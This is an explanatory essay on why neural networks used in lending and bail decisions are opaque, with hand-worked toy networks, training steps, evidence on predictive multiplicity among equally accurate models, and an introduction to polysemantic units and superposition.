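# Opaque neural networks and the acceptance of unexplained decisions

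## How hidden units turn an application into a decision

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns a list of numbers into an output by passing them through layers of simple calculations. Each calculation depends on adjustable numbers, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training changes them a little at a time to reduce the program's errors on past examples. Neural networks can recognise faces, translate text and estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and they often do so well. But even the people who built a network frequently cannot say why it gave a particular output, and this becomes a public matter when the output helps decide what happens to a person.

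Two such people, both invented, will serve as examples. One applied for a loan, and the bank turned her down. The other is waiting for trial, and a judge denied him bail, partly because a computer program had rated him a high risk for missing his court date. Both ask why. Whether anyone can answer them, and whether a society may go on making such decisions if nobody can, depends a good deal on how the information on a form is turned into a decision. The loan applicant's case is easier to follow in numbers.

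### A loan network small enough to do by hand

The bank's program receives *input variables*, which are facts about the case written as numbers. Income is one, and a yes-or-no fact can be entered as 1 or 0. The number the program produces is the *output*. In lending and bail, it is usually a *risk score*, which estimates how likely a person is to default, reoffend or miss a court date. To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to choose a *classification threshold*, the score above which the bank refuses the loan or the court treats the defendant as high-risk.

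The *hidden units* are between the input and the output. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. It adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's *activation*. Jurafsky and Martin's teaching slides, *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, work through one unit with inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The total is 0.87, which an S-shaped function called the sigmoid converts to a value between 0 and 1, in this case 0.70. A simpler function, more common today, keeps the total if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative, which is written as max(0, total).

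Now suppose that the bank asks only two questions. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant moved home this year and 0 if not, and let x2 be 1 if the applicant changed jobs. The network has two hidden units, h1 and h2:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

risk score = h1 − 2·h2

The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. No real bank uses this network, but its arithmetic is a standard textbook example. *Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) uses the same weights to compute "exclusive or", the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

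The borrower moved home and kept her job, so x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The first hidden unit, h1, adds them and gets 1. The second, h2, adds them, subtracts 1 and gets 0. Her risk score is 1 − 2·0, which is 1, and the bank refuses. An applicant who changed jobs and did not move gets the same result. For an applicant who did neither, the total in h2 is −1, the function turns it into 0, and the score is 0. For an applicant who did both, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the score is 2 − 2, which is also 0.

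| Moved home (x1) | Changed jobs (x2) | h1 | h2 | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | lend |

The network consists of six weights, a constant and a rule about negative numbers. It contains no explanation for this pattern, though a reader can easily make one up. Perhaps somebody who moves and changes jobs in the same year has relocated for a better post, while somebody who does only one of the two may be in difficulty. That explanation is plausible and might even be true, but the network does not use it. If the output were renamed "risk of missing a court date", the same arithmetic would count against the defendant.

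The threshold is also separate from the weights. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, its exact position between them hardly matters. A real network produces scores across a range, so a bank that lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 refuses some loans it would have approved, without changing any weights. The bank chooses the threshold and can explain that part of a refusal, however opaque the network is.

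### What a single weighted sum cannot do

A short proof shows that a simple points system cannot produce the pattern in the table, though a bank might reasonably prefer one. Such a system would give a fixed number of points for moving home and a fixed number for changing jobs, add them up, and refuse anyone whose total is above a threshold.

Moving adds w1 points to an applicant's score, changing jobs adds w2, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above the threshold t. (Adding a constant to everybody's score makes no difference, since the bank can shift the threshold by the same amount.) The applicant who did neither scores 0 and should get the loan, so t is at least 0. The bank should refuse the applicant who only moved, so w1 is greater than t, and the applicant who only changed jobs, so w2 is greater than t. Then w1 + w2 is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, w1 + w2 is also greater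 than t, so the bank must refuse the applicant who did both, even though that applicant should get the loan. No choice of points avoids this contradiction, and refusing people *below* a threshold only reverses the inequalities.

The bank could still look for the best weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate the one that minimizes the average squared error, and find that both weights are zero and the constant is one half. Every applicant therefore scores 0.5, so the bank cannot use the score to tell them apart.

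A weighted sum cannot reproduce the loan network's decisions, because each input variable in it pushes the score in the same direction for every applicant. In the loan network, changing jobs raises the score from 0 to 1 for an applicant who has not moved, and lowers it from 1 to 0 for one who has. Statisticians call this an interaction between variables. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams that did much to bring hidden units into use, describes the same difficulty in terms of similarity. A network without hidden units tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs, but here the two applicants with the least in common, the one who did neither and the one who did both, must receive the same answer.

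Hidden units get around the problem by describing the applicants differently. In the loan network, h1 counts how many of the two events happened, and h2 is 1 only when both did. The person who did neither is now (0, 0), the person who did both is (2, 1), and the two people whom the bank should refuse are both (1, 0). A weighted sum of h1 and h2 can separate those two from the others. The drawback, a small one in this case, is that the borrower who moved and the borrower who changed jobs have become the same point, so the final step, which produces the score, has no information about which event occurred.

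The hidden units need the nonlinear function. Without it, the score becomes (x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2. This is a single weighted sum again, and it gives the highest risk score, 2, to the applicant who neither moved nor changed jobs. Adding more layers would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. In this example, the entire gain from having hidden units comes from the function turning a −1 into a 0.

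There are other ways to reach the same four decisions. Rumelhart and colleagues show a network with only one hidden unit, which switches on when both inputs are 1 and then subtracts 2 from what the output unit receives. Someone who saw only the decisions could not tell which of the two networks had made them. Rumelhart and colleagues also point out that the network would need no hidden units if it had a third input that was 1 exactly when the first two were both 1. For the bank, this would mean adding a third box to the form, "both in the same year", and scoring the three boxes +1, +1 and −2.

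The points table and the network agree on every applicant, but only the table needed an analyst to decide that the combination mattered, name it and put it on the form. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a network's training examples specify what the final output should be, but not what the layers in between should do to produce it. Those layers are called "hidden" for this reason, not because they are secret. Their units would still be hidden in this sense if a bank published every weight.

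### From six weights to millions

A larger network repeats the same operation, with the activations of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. A network with many layers is called "deep". Suppose a bank's network takes 100 input variables and has three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, with every unit connected to every unit in the layer before. Connecting the inputs to the first hidden layer takes 100,000 weights. Each of the two steps between hidden layers takes a million, and the output takes another 1,000. The total is 2,101,000 weights, compared with six in the loan network.

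A clerk who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would need a little over 24 days to do the multiplications for a single application. A computer does them almost at once. This network is small by current standards; Goodfellow and colleagues were already writing about billions of adjustable numbers in 2016.

Even if the clerk finishes the calculation, checks every step and gets the correct score, the clerk still has nothing to tell the borrower. With two hidden units, we could say "h2 is 1 when both events happened", which is a statement about borrowers. We could say this partly because a person had picked whole numbers for the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that training would usually not arrive at anything so clean. With 3,000 units and untidy weights, the clerk has a very long sum but no equivalent statement about borrowers.

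In one sense, a trained network is completely open. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that every weight is there to inspect and that a computer can carry out every step. But the formula generally has no intelligible reading in terms of what the network is about. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes between inspecting and surveying. We can *inspect* any weight of a trained network at any time, but we cannot *survey* the weights, that is, take in together everything that matters to the result.

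This is the usual reason for calling a network a *black box*. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe a black box as a model whose inputs and outputs we can see without seeing why it produces those outputs. They add that a system may be opaque to some people and not to others, so we always need to specify to whom it is a black box. The loan network is a black box to the borrower if the bank keeps the formula secret, but not to anyone who has read the table.

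*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) provides two further terms. *Prediction opacity* means that nobody can say why a trained network gives a certain output for a certain input. *Learning opacity* means that nobody can say how training produced the network's weights. The borrower who wants to know why she was refused faces prediction opacity. An engineer who repeats the training, gets different weights and cannot explain the difference faces learning opacity, which remains even with complete access to the training run.

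### Secrecy, unfamiliarity and complexity

Size is only one reason a borrower may not understand a decision. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) examines systems that sort and rank people, including credit scoring, and distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and the way machine learning works at scale.

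The borrower could meet all of them in turn. She asks for the formula and the bank says it is confidential, which is secrecy the bank could end by sending it to her. If the bank sends her the three lines above, she can't understand them because she has never seen "max(0, …)", but a friend with some school mathematics could explain it. If the bank instead uses the network with two million weights, publishes all of them, and pays for any expert she likes, the expert can reproduce her score to the last decimal place but may still be unable to say what in her application led to it. This opacity remains after publication and education, and it comes from the network.

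Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, makes a related distinction based on who lacks the reasons for a decision. Often an institution could find out the reasons but does not pass them on, as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided". Müller calls this shallow opacity, treats it as a matter of power, and says it can arise with any sort of data analysis. He links machine learning to a different situation, in which the bank's own experts cannot find out the reasons either.

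The distinction matters because many scores in lending and bail do not come from neural networks. A lender may use a table of points, or a logistic regression, which is one weighted sum passed through the S-shaped function described above, with no hidden units. COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, and Doboszewski and Elder note that its documentation does not suggest a model too complex to follow. A defendant who cannot find out why such a program rated him as high-risk has a complaint against the people who own it and the court that relies on it. Publishing the formula would meet much of that complaint.

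So his case is poor evidence on whether a society can live with neural networks. Likewise, evidence that a large network's opacity does no harm, perhaps because its scores are very accurate, would not justify an agency in withholding a points table that fits on one page. A company can also keep a neural network secret, and disclosing it would then end the secrecy but not the opacity, which is the harder obstacle.

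### Three things that "why" can mean

The borrower's "why?" is also ambiguous. She may want to know how the system works, why it decided *her* case as it did, or what justifies the decision. People tend to confuse these questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The question of how the system works is not specific to the applicant. For the invented network, the three lines of arithmetic answer it completely. For a large network, a bank may accurately describe the layers, input variables and training procedure without helping her understand the decision on her own application.

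The small network's decision in her case can be explained equally well. She moved home and kept her job, which made h1 equal to 1 and h2 equal to 0, and the resulting score of 1 is above the threshold. For the large network, the corresponding explanation is the clerk's 24 days of multiplication, which is complete but unusable.

Whether the decision is justified is a separate question. Müller argues that a person who asks why their credit card application was rejected wants more than a causal story. The applicant wants reasons, and worries that the decision rests on the wrong criteria, such as one that works against foreigners. The loan network is as transparent as a network can be, but knowing all six of its weights doesn't provide those reasons. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to look beyond the arithmetic and ask whether past borrowers who had only moved home really defaulted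 more often, whether moving home stands in for some fact that the bank should not use, and whether it is fair to hold a move against a person whose landlord sold the house.

It follows that a bank can be fully transparent and still have no justification to offer. Doboszewski and Elder think that something close to the reverse, having a justification without being able to explain, is possible in astronomy, where scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable so long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. Their argument is serious, but it concerns objects such as black holes, which are not owed reasons. Whether a borrower or a defendant is owed more than good evidence of reliability is a moral and legal question that arithmetic cannot settle.

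Müller limits the demand for explanation in two ways. First, people ask one another for some justification rather than complete transparency, and they ask for more as the stakes rise. In legal decisions and safety-critical work, the required level is very high and codified. Second, people are the ones who have to explain. For now, the aim is for the people who use a system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The defendant would therefore ask the judge for an explanation, and the borrower would ask the bank. United States law already requires part of the bank's explanation, since lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. If the bank uses a network with two million weights, the obvious first place to look for those reasons is the training process that set the weights.

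## How training sets the weights and why it leaves no reasons behind

Training sets the two million weights, and nobody at the bank picks them. The bank has records of past loans, each listing a borrower's input variables and whether the borrower defaulted. The right answer for a record, 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, is its *target*. A formula called the *loss* measures how far the network's score is from the target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss across the records.

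The usual method is *gradient descent*. For each weight, a computer works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with another record or batch of records. The developers control the size of the adjustments with a number called the *learning rate*.

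### One step, worked by hand

The loan network's score is h1 − 2·h2. Suppose the hidden weights are already set, but the two output weights start at 1 and −1, so the score starts as h1 − h2.

The first record belongs to someone who moved home, changed jobs and repaid the loan. For this person h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the score is 1, and the target is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, ½·(score − target)², it comes to 0.5. The slope for each output weight is then the error times the activation which that weight multiplies. The error is 1, so the slopes are 2 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training subtracts a tenth of each slope:

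new weight on h1 = 1 − 0.1·2 = 0.8

new weight on h2 = −1 − 0.1·1 = −1.1

The score for this record is now 2·0.8 − 1.1, which is 0.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125.

The step also lowers the score of our borrower, who moved home and kept her job. Her h1 is 1 and her h2 is 0. Her score was 1, which is correct according to the bank's records in this example, and it falls to 0.8. The calculation used no information about people like her, but her score depends on a weight that the step changed in response to somebody else's record.

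If the next record belongs to someone like her who defaulted, the error is −0.2 and the weight on h1 rises back to 0.82. That raises the score of the person who did both from 0.5 to 0.54. After enough passes through the records, the weights settle at 1 and −2, and every score is right.

Hidden weights are harder to adjust, because the records contain no targets for hidden units. The 1986 chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues brought the solution, *backpropagation*, into wide use. The computer runs the network forwards to get the score, then works backwards from the error, multiplying by the weights, to find how much each hidden unit contributed to it.

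In the same first step, before anything has changed, training would also adjust the weight from x1 to h2. Because x1 is 1, raising this weight slightly raises h2 by the same amount, and the score falls by that amount because h2 has an output weight of −1. The slope is the product of the error, the output weight and the input, 1·(−1)·1 = −1, so training would raise the hidden weight from 1 to 1.1. For someone who neither moved nor changed jobs, h2 stays at 0 even if the weight changes slightly, so training on that record doesn't change the weight. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights in a network, which is why the method is practical with millions of them.

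A training step uses only an error, some activations, the current weights and a learning rate. The weight on h1 fell by 0.2 because one score was too high while h1 was 2. Neither this step nor any later one includes a statement such as "people who relocate for a better job tend to repay". An engineer who logged every step would have a complete history of the weights, and could use it to explain how the weight on h1 came to be 0.82, but not why moving home should count against anybody.

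Developers also don't need such a statement to use the network. According to Stein and Raidl, they usually test the trained network on records kept out of training. They generally accept it if it predicts well, and otherwise change the settings and train again.

### Is some of this opacity permanent?

Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity, the opacity of training itself, to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems such as weather and animal populations.

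Training is sensitive to its starting point. It has to begin from random weights, because two hidden units with identical weights would get identical adjustments and stay identical. Stein and Raidl illustrate this sensitivity with a formula from population biology, in which starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead after ten rounds to about 0.53 and 0.996. Their evidence about networks concerns the method for drawing the random weights rather than the exact numbers drawn. In one experiment they cite, changing a single parameter of the method determined whether training worked at all. In another, the choice of method changed the error on new cases by up to 12 percentage points.

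The next property is feedback, which the loan network already has. How far a hidden weight moves depends on the current output weight, which is also changing. In a large network, every weight can potentially affect how every other weight moves next. Researchers have no workable formula for predicting the final weights of a realistic network, so they mostly run the training and observe what happens. This approach has the usual weaknesses of experiments, including results that others cannot reproduce.

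The result of training also depends on which records are used and in what order. If the record of the person who only moved had come first in the worked example, it would have changed nothing, because her score was still correct at that point. The weight on h1 would then have finished the two steps at 0.8 instead of 0.82. Stein and Raidl cite a much larger effect from an experiment by Koh and Liang, in which changing one training picture too slightly for the eye to see flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test pictures.

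Stein and Raidl argue that these properties are part of how networks learn, so removing them would produce a different kind of system. They conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible", and that the search for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable models from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

The argument is persuasive about fine detail, since nobody should expect to work out the final weights of a large network without running the training. It is less persuasive as a limit on understanding in general, partly for reasons Stein and Raidl themselves supply. An engineer can store the *random seed*, the number that fixes the computer's random choices, and repeat a training run with one record missing, whereas a meteorologist cannot rerun a day's weather with one cloud removed. Stein and Raidl grant that researchers have a complete and accurate description of the process.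 Researchers lack the ability to foresee the broad effects of a choice without doing the calculation, but that ability comes in degrees and can improve. Someone who knows which recipe for starting weights makes training fail already has a little of it.

We can also have a good theory of a whole system without being able to predict its details. Biologists cannot predict what will happen to each hare, but they can analyse equations for the numbers of hares and foxes, and Stein and Raidl suggest looking for similarly coarse descriptions of networks. Some theory of this kind exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) surveys mathematical work on deep learning, including results that can explain why training succeeds in extremely wide networks whose internal representations change slowly. Zhao adds that such results may leave out how a network forms new representations, which is probably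 what we'd most like to know.

It is therefore reasonable to conjecture that the details of training "may be irreducible", but whether its coarser features are too is an open question. The answer matters less to the borrower than it might seem, because a full theory of training would not justify refusing her the loan, and researchers can examine the finished network without such a theory.

### Two networks that agree on every record

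The same four decisions can come from different calculations, as the version with one hidden unit showed. Here is another network for the same bank:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

risk score = h1 + h2

The original loan network (the counting network) counts how many of the two events happened, and the new one (the comparing network) compares them. In the comparing network, h1 is 1 only for someone who moved and kept the same job, and h2 is 1 only for someone who changed jobs and didn't move. The two networks produce the same scores, and therefore the same decisions, for all four possible applicants, and both have a loss of zero. A million more records of the same four kinds would give the bank no reason to prefer either one.

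Now suppose the bank starts to accept half-answers. A move to another flat in the same building counts as 0.5, and so does a new job with the same employer. One applicant has done both.

| Applicant | Counting network: h1, h2 | Score | Comparing network: h1, h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Moved only (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Changed jobs only (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
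| Both events (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Half of each (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The counting network adds the two halves to get one event, and its output is a refusal of the loan, while the comparing network outputs an approval because it finds no difference between the halves. Past records cannot be used to determine which is right, because they contain nobody like this applicant.

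The data and the demand for accuracy do not determine which of several models training will produce, a general problem that machine-learning researchers call *underspecification*. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes two consequences. *Procedural multiplicity* means equally accurate models reach their outputs in different ways, as the two networks do for the first four applicants. *Predictive multiplicity* means they give different outputs for the same person, as they do for the applicant with the two halves.

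Our borrower, who moved but kept her job, is a case of procedural multiplicity. Both networks refuse her, the counting network through a unit that registers that one event occurred but not which one, and the comparing network through a unit that responds to moving without changing jobs. An engineer who read the hidden units would explain the same refusal to her differently depending on which network the bank happened to train.

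### How often equally accurate models disagree about a person

Real lenders and courts have far messier data than this, and no model fits it perfectly, so researchers look at all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. They call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Credit data can easily produce such models. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) measured how many candidate models belong in the set for nine public credit data sets, and the measure reached its maximum, 1, on four of them. This does not show how often the models disagree about individual borrowers.

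In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data from RisCanvi, a program that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and had a computer search for points tables, with whole-number weights, that predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison within five years. It found 78 tables with nearly the same error on the training records and similar gaps in error rates between groups of prisoners. Singh and Castillo then applied all 78 to the 1,881 people released in 2019.

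Two tables picked at random give the same answer for a randomly picked person 91 percent of the time. But all 78 tables gave the same answer for only about 70 percent of people. For the other roughly 30 percent, whichever table was used, at least one equally good table would have given the opposite answer. Most of these people had scores near the threshold.

Singh and Castillo found that their tables largely made the same mistakes, even though the weights varied a good deal from table to table. Otherwise the tables could have disagreed much more often. Two models that each misjudge 30 percent of people could disagree about 60 percent of them if they never misjudged the same person.

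Results from other data are less reassuring. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, on the public data on defendants whom COMPAS had scored. With 500 trees of similar accuracy, about 48 percent of people received at least one conflicting prediction. With an exhaustive collection of more than two million trees, about 52 percent did.

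These figures are better compared with the 30 percent from Catalonia than with the 91 percent, and even that comparison is loose. A person counts as contested if the result from just one of two million trees differs from the rest, and adding trees can only increase the number of people contested. Singh and Castillo also excluded tables in which progress in rehabilitation raised a prisoner's score, and they think restrictions like this may have left less room for disagreement.

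All of these models were points tables or small trees that anyone can read. So predictive multiplicity also occurs in readable models, and publishing a formula does not remove it. But neural networks may add to it, because chance affects their training more. Miller and Blume (2026) compared networks directly with logistic regression in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They simulated a population with known true risks, trained each kind of model 100 times, and tested it on 10,000 people. With 500 training examples, the models were right about 72 to 74 percent of the time on average.

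For people whose true risk was between 40 and 50 percent, the individual estimates were much less alike than the averages:

| What changed between the 100 runs (500 training examples) | Logistic regression, solver without randomness | Network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample of training records each time | 26 points | 49 points |
| The same records, a new random seed | 0 points | 14 points |

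Each figure is the width, in percentage points of estimated risk, of the range containing the middle 95 percent of a person's 100 estimates. With a range of 49 points, one estimate could lead to a comfortable approval and another to a clear refusal for the same person. With 5,000 training examples and new samples each time, the ranges shrank to about 8 points for logistic regression and 15 for the network.

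In Miller and Blume's figures for 500 examples, the effect of changing the seed was less than a third of the effect of drawing new training data (14 points against 49), which doesn't support their description of the two as "comparable". Hidden units don't account for all 14 points. When they trained logistic regression, which has no hidden units, by gradient descent with records in random order, changing the seed moved its estimates across about 8 points.

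A model's scores can vary without changing the decisions based on them. In data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, Miller and Blume again found that networks gave more variable estimates than logistic regression. Much of the variation was among patients far above the treatment threshold of about 7 percent, whose classification usually stayed the same. A lender might find the same with applicants far from its threshold, depending on its data and where it set the threshold. In court, a judge sees the score and then decides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity generally does not test whether a different model output would change the human's decision.

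### What becomes of "the reason" for a refusal

Suppose the bank trains 100 equally accurate networks, and 60 of them would refuse our borrower. The bank uses one of the 60 and tells her that her recent move tipped the score. This is true of that network, but it tells us much less about her as a borrower, since 40 equally accurate networks would have given her the loan. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares this to a coin flip by the developer. We can't tell from error rates whether such an arbitrary choice wrongs her, because that is a moral question.

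If all 100 networks would refuse her, she has less cause to blame chance in the training, but the reason for the refusal may still vary from network to network. Singh and Castillo's tables agreed about most prisoners while giving quite different weights to the same facts. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports a similar problem with models of student performance. Changing only the seed used in training greatly changed how important each input variable appeared to be. Repeating the explanation method on the same model with different seeds changed the results much less, so the instability came mainly from the models.

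Reasons also go out of date. In an example from *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026), a bank tells a rejected applicant to raise her credit score by 50 points. This could take her months, and by then the bank may have retrained its model, so she could follow the advice exactly and still be refused. One remedy is to give only advice that would lead to approval under most of the models the bank might plausibly adopt. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this pushes people towards the profile of the majority and widens the gaps between groups. They propose that the bank take on some of the burden by choosing, from among equally good new models, one that approves applicants who followed its earlier advice.

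The simplest way to reduce the effect of multiplicity on the original decision is to average over several models. A bank can train the same network from several seeds and let the copies vote, so that the result depends less on any one seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists this standard technique among the safe uses of seeds. But five copies of the bank's network have more than ten million weights between them, and the vote still depends on which past borrowers happened to be in the records. Explanations can also remain fragile. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) studied models that combine many randomly trained parts and found that simple explanations of what would have changed a decision may fail after retraining on the same data.

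*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a more selective method, which looks for groups of cases on which good models disagree and moves the predictions there towards the known outcomes of similar cases. This can make the models more consistent, but somebody would also have to explain the corrections.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the acceptable tables produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this policy wrongly flagged 28 percent of the people who did not reoffend, compared with an average of 43 percent for the best single tables they started from. It missed 31 percent of those who did reoffend, compared with 17 percent for the single tables. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally, stayed at about 70 percent. A court might reasonably accept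 more missed reoffenders in return for fewer false flags. A bank has less reason to adopt such a policy, because it would lend to anyone whom at least one model approved, and each additional model could only add approvals.

The bank could instead disclose the disagreement. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a *conflict ratio*, the share of equally good models that are in the minority on a person's case. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the example of 100 networks, our borrower's ratio is 0.4. They want suppliers of such systems to make these ratios available to the institutions using them, and they say the institutions should not rely on the system alone when the ratio is high. They argue that this would help suppliers meet the accuracy requirements of the European Union's AI Act, but accept that it goes beyond what the Act requires of the institutions.

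The idea takes fairly little computation to carry out. In experiments, a few hundred models gave a good approximation, as long as the developers varied the training records as well as the settings and seeds. Training every model on the same records understated the conflict. A ratio of zero therefore calls for some caution, because it can mean either that the models all agree or that the developers did not try enough different ones. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) recommends similar checks for training methods that add random noise to protect people's data, and suggests that institutions use the results to decide whether to act on a model's output at all.

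A ratio of 0.4 would be useful to the borrower because she would know that her case was close and have grounds to ask for a person to review it. She still wouldn't know which facts made it close. To find out, the bank's engineers would have to work out what the hidden units respond to.

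## Why a hidden unit rarely stands for one idea

A hidden unit rarely responds to just one thing the engineers could name, such as a recent move or an unstable income, so they can't explain the decision about our borrower by listing which units were active. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Burrell found that its hidden units did not match the parts a person would probably mention when explaining how to tell digits apart, such as the closed curve in a 9 or the horizontal bar in a 7. The network sorts the digits without splitting the task into steps that a person would recognise.

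Hidden units are easier to interpret in a network that reads digits than in one that assesses loan applications, because we know what the parts of a 7 are but have no agreed list of the parts of a loan application.

### One idea across many units

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture or a combination of circumstances in an application. The simplest way to represent features is to give each one its own hidden unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a *local representation* in *Distributed Representations*. In a *distributed representation*, each feature is a pattern of activations over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many features.

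Suppose a bank's network has four hidden units, each either on or off, with which to record six unusual circumstances. A local representation has room for only four of them. But four units form six different pairs, so each circumstance can have a pair to itself:

| Circumstance | Units that switch on |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1 and 2 |
| Inheritance | 1 and 3 |
| Long illness | 1 and 4 |
| Divorce | 2 and 3 |
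| New baby | 2 and 4 |
| Year abroad | 3 and 4 |

Unit 1 now switches on for a bankruptcy, an inheritance and a long illness. An engineer who studied only this unit would struggle to say what it represented, yet units 1 and 3 together unambiguously identify an inheritance. Hinton and colleagues note that, in their own examples, each active unit is less specific than in a local representation, but the combination is far more specific.

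The scheme fails when an applicant has more than one of these circumstances. The network cannot distinguish an applicant who went bankrupt and spent a year abroad from one with an inheritance and a new baby, because both switch on all four units. Hinton and colleagues warn that such codes work only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

Sharing units also helps a network learn. Hinton and colleagues observe that if you find out that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network in which the two apes have similar patterns makes this inference automatically, because changing the weights for one pattern also affects the other. Something similar happened in our worked example of training, where another person's record changed the borrower's score through a hidden unit they shared. If every fact had its own unit,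 the network would learn much less from one case about the next, so engineers cannot forbid sharing without losing some of this learning.

### What single units respond to

Some hidden units do have a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions units in an image network that detect curves, and others that detect dog heads or cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers have found units in text-processing networks that track quotation marks, brackets and line length.

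A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated things, as unit 1 does in the table. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the unit's activation affect what the network does about each of those things. This excludes units that are merely active.

Elhage and colleagues write that units with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what the roughly 307,000 units in GPT-2, an earlier language model, responded to. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 percent, captured more than half of the variation in the unit's activation. The other 98 percent of units aren't necessarily polysemantic, because GPT-4 may have missed a simple meaning, or the meaning may need a long description. The post also says that some units have no meaningful pattern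 at all.

Whether a unit has one meaning or several also depends on what we count as one idea. In the loan network, h1 responds to moving home and to changing jobs. We could call it polysemantic, or say that it counts disruptions, which is a single idea. The weights don't determine which description to use, so a person has to choose.

### Three features in two units

With on-off units, the shared patterns were easy to see. Hidden units usually have graded activations, and then it helps to draw them. We can plot the activations of two units as a point on a sheet of paper, the first unit's across and the second's upwards, and represent each feature as an arrow from the centre. Two arrows at right angles would not interfere with each other at all, but a flat sheet has no room for a third at right angles to both. The best we can do for three equally important features is to spread the arrows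 evenly, at 120 degrees:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−1/2, √3/2)

C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If a feature is present, its arrow is added to the activations. To read a feature back, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's arrow and add the two results. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are both −0.5, although neither is there. The function max(0, …) from the loan network then replaces the negative readings with zero, which leaves exactly the right answer. (In this example, the two units themselves may have negative activations, and the function comes in only at the reading.)

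| Features present | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both present, each reads at half strength. The arrows cancel when all three features are present, so the network cannot distinguish an applicant with all of them from one with none.

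Storing more features than there are units in this way, as overlapping patterns, is called *superposition*. It makes both units polysemantic. The first unit's activation is positive for A and negative for B or C, and the second's separates B from C but is zero for A.

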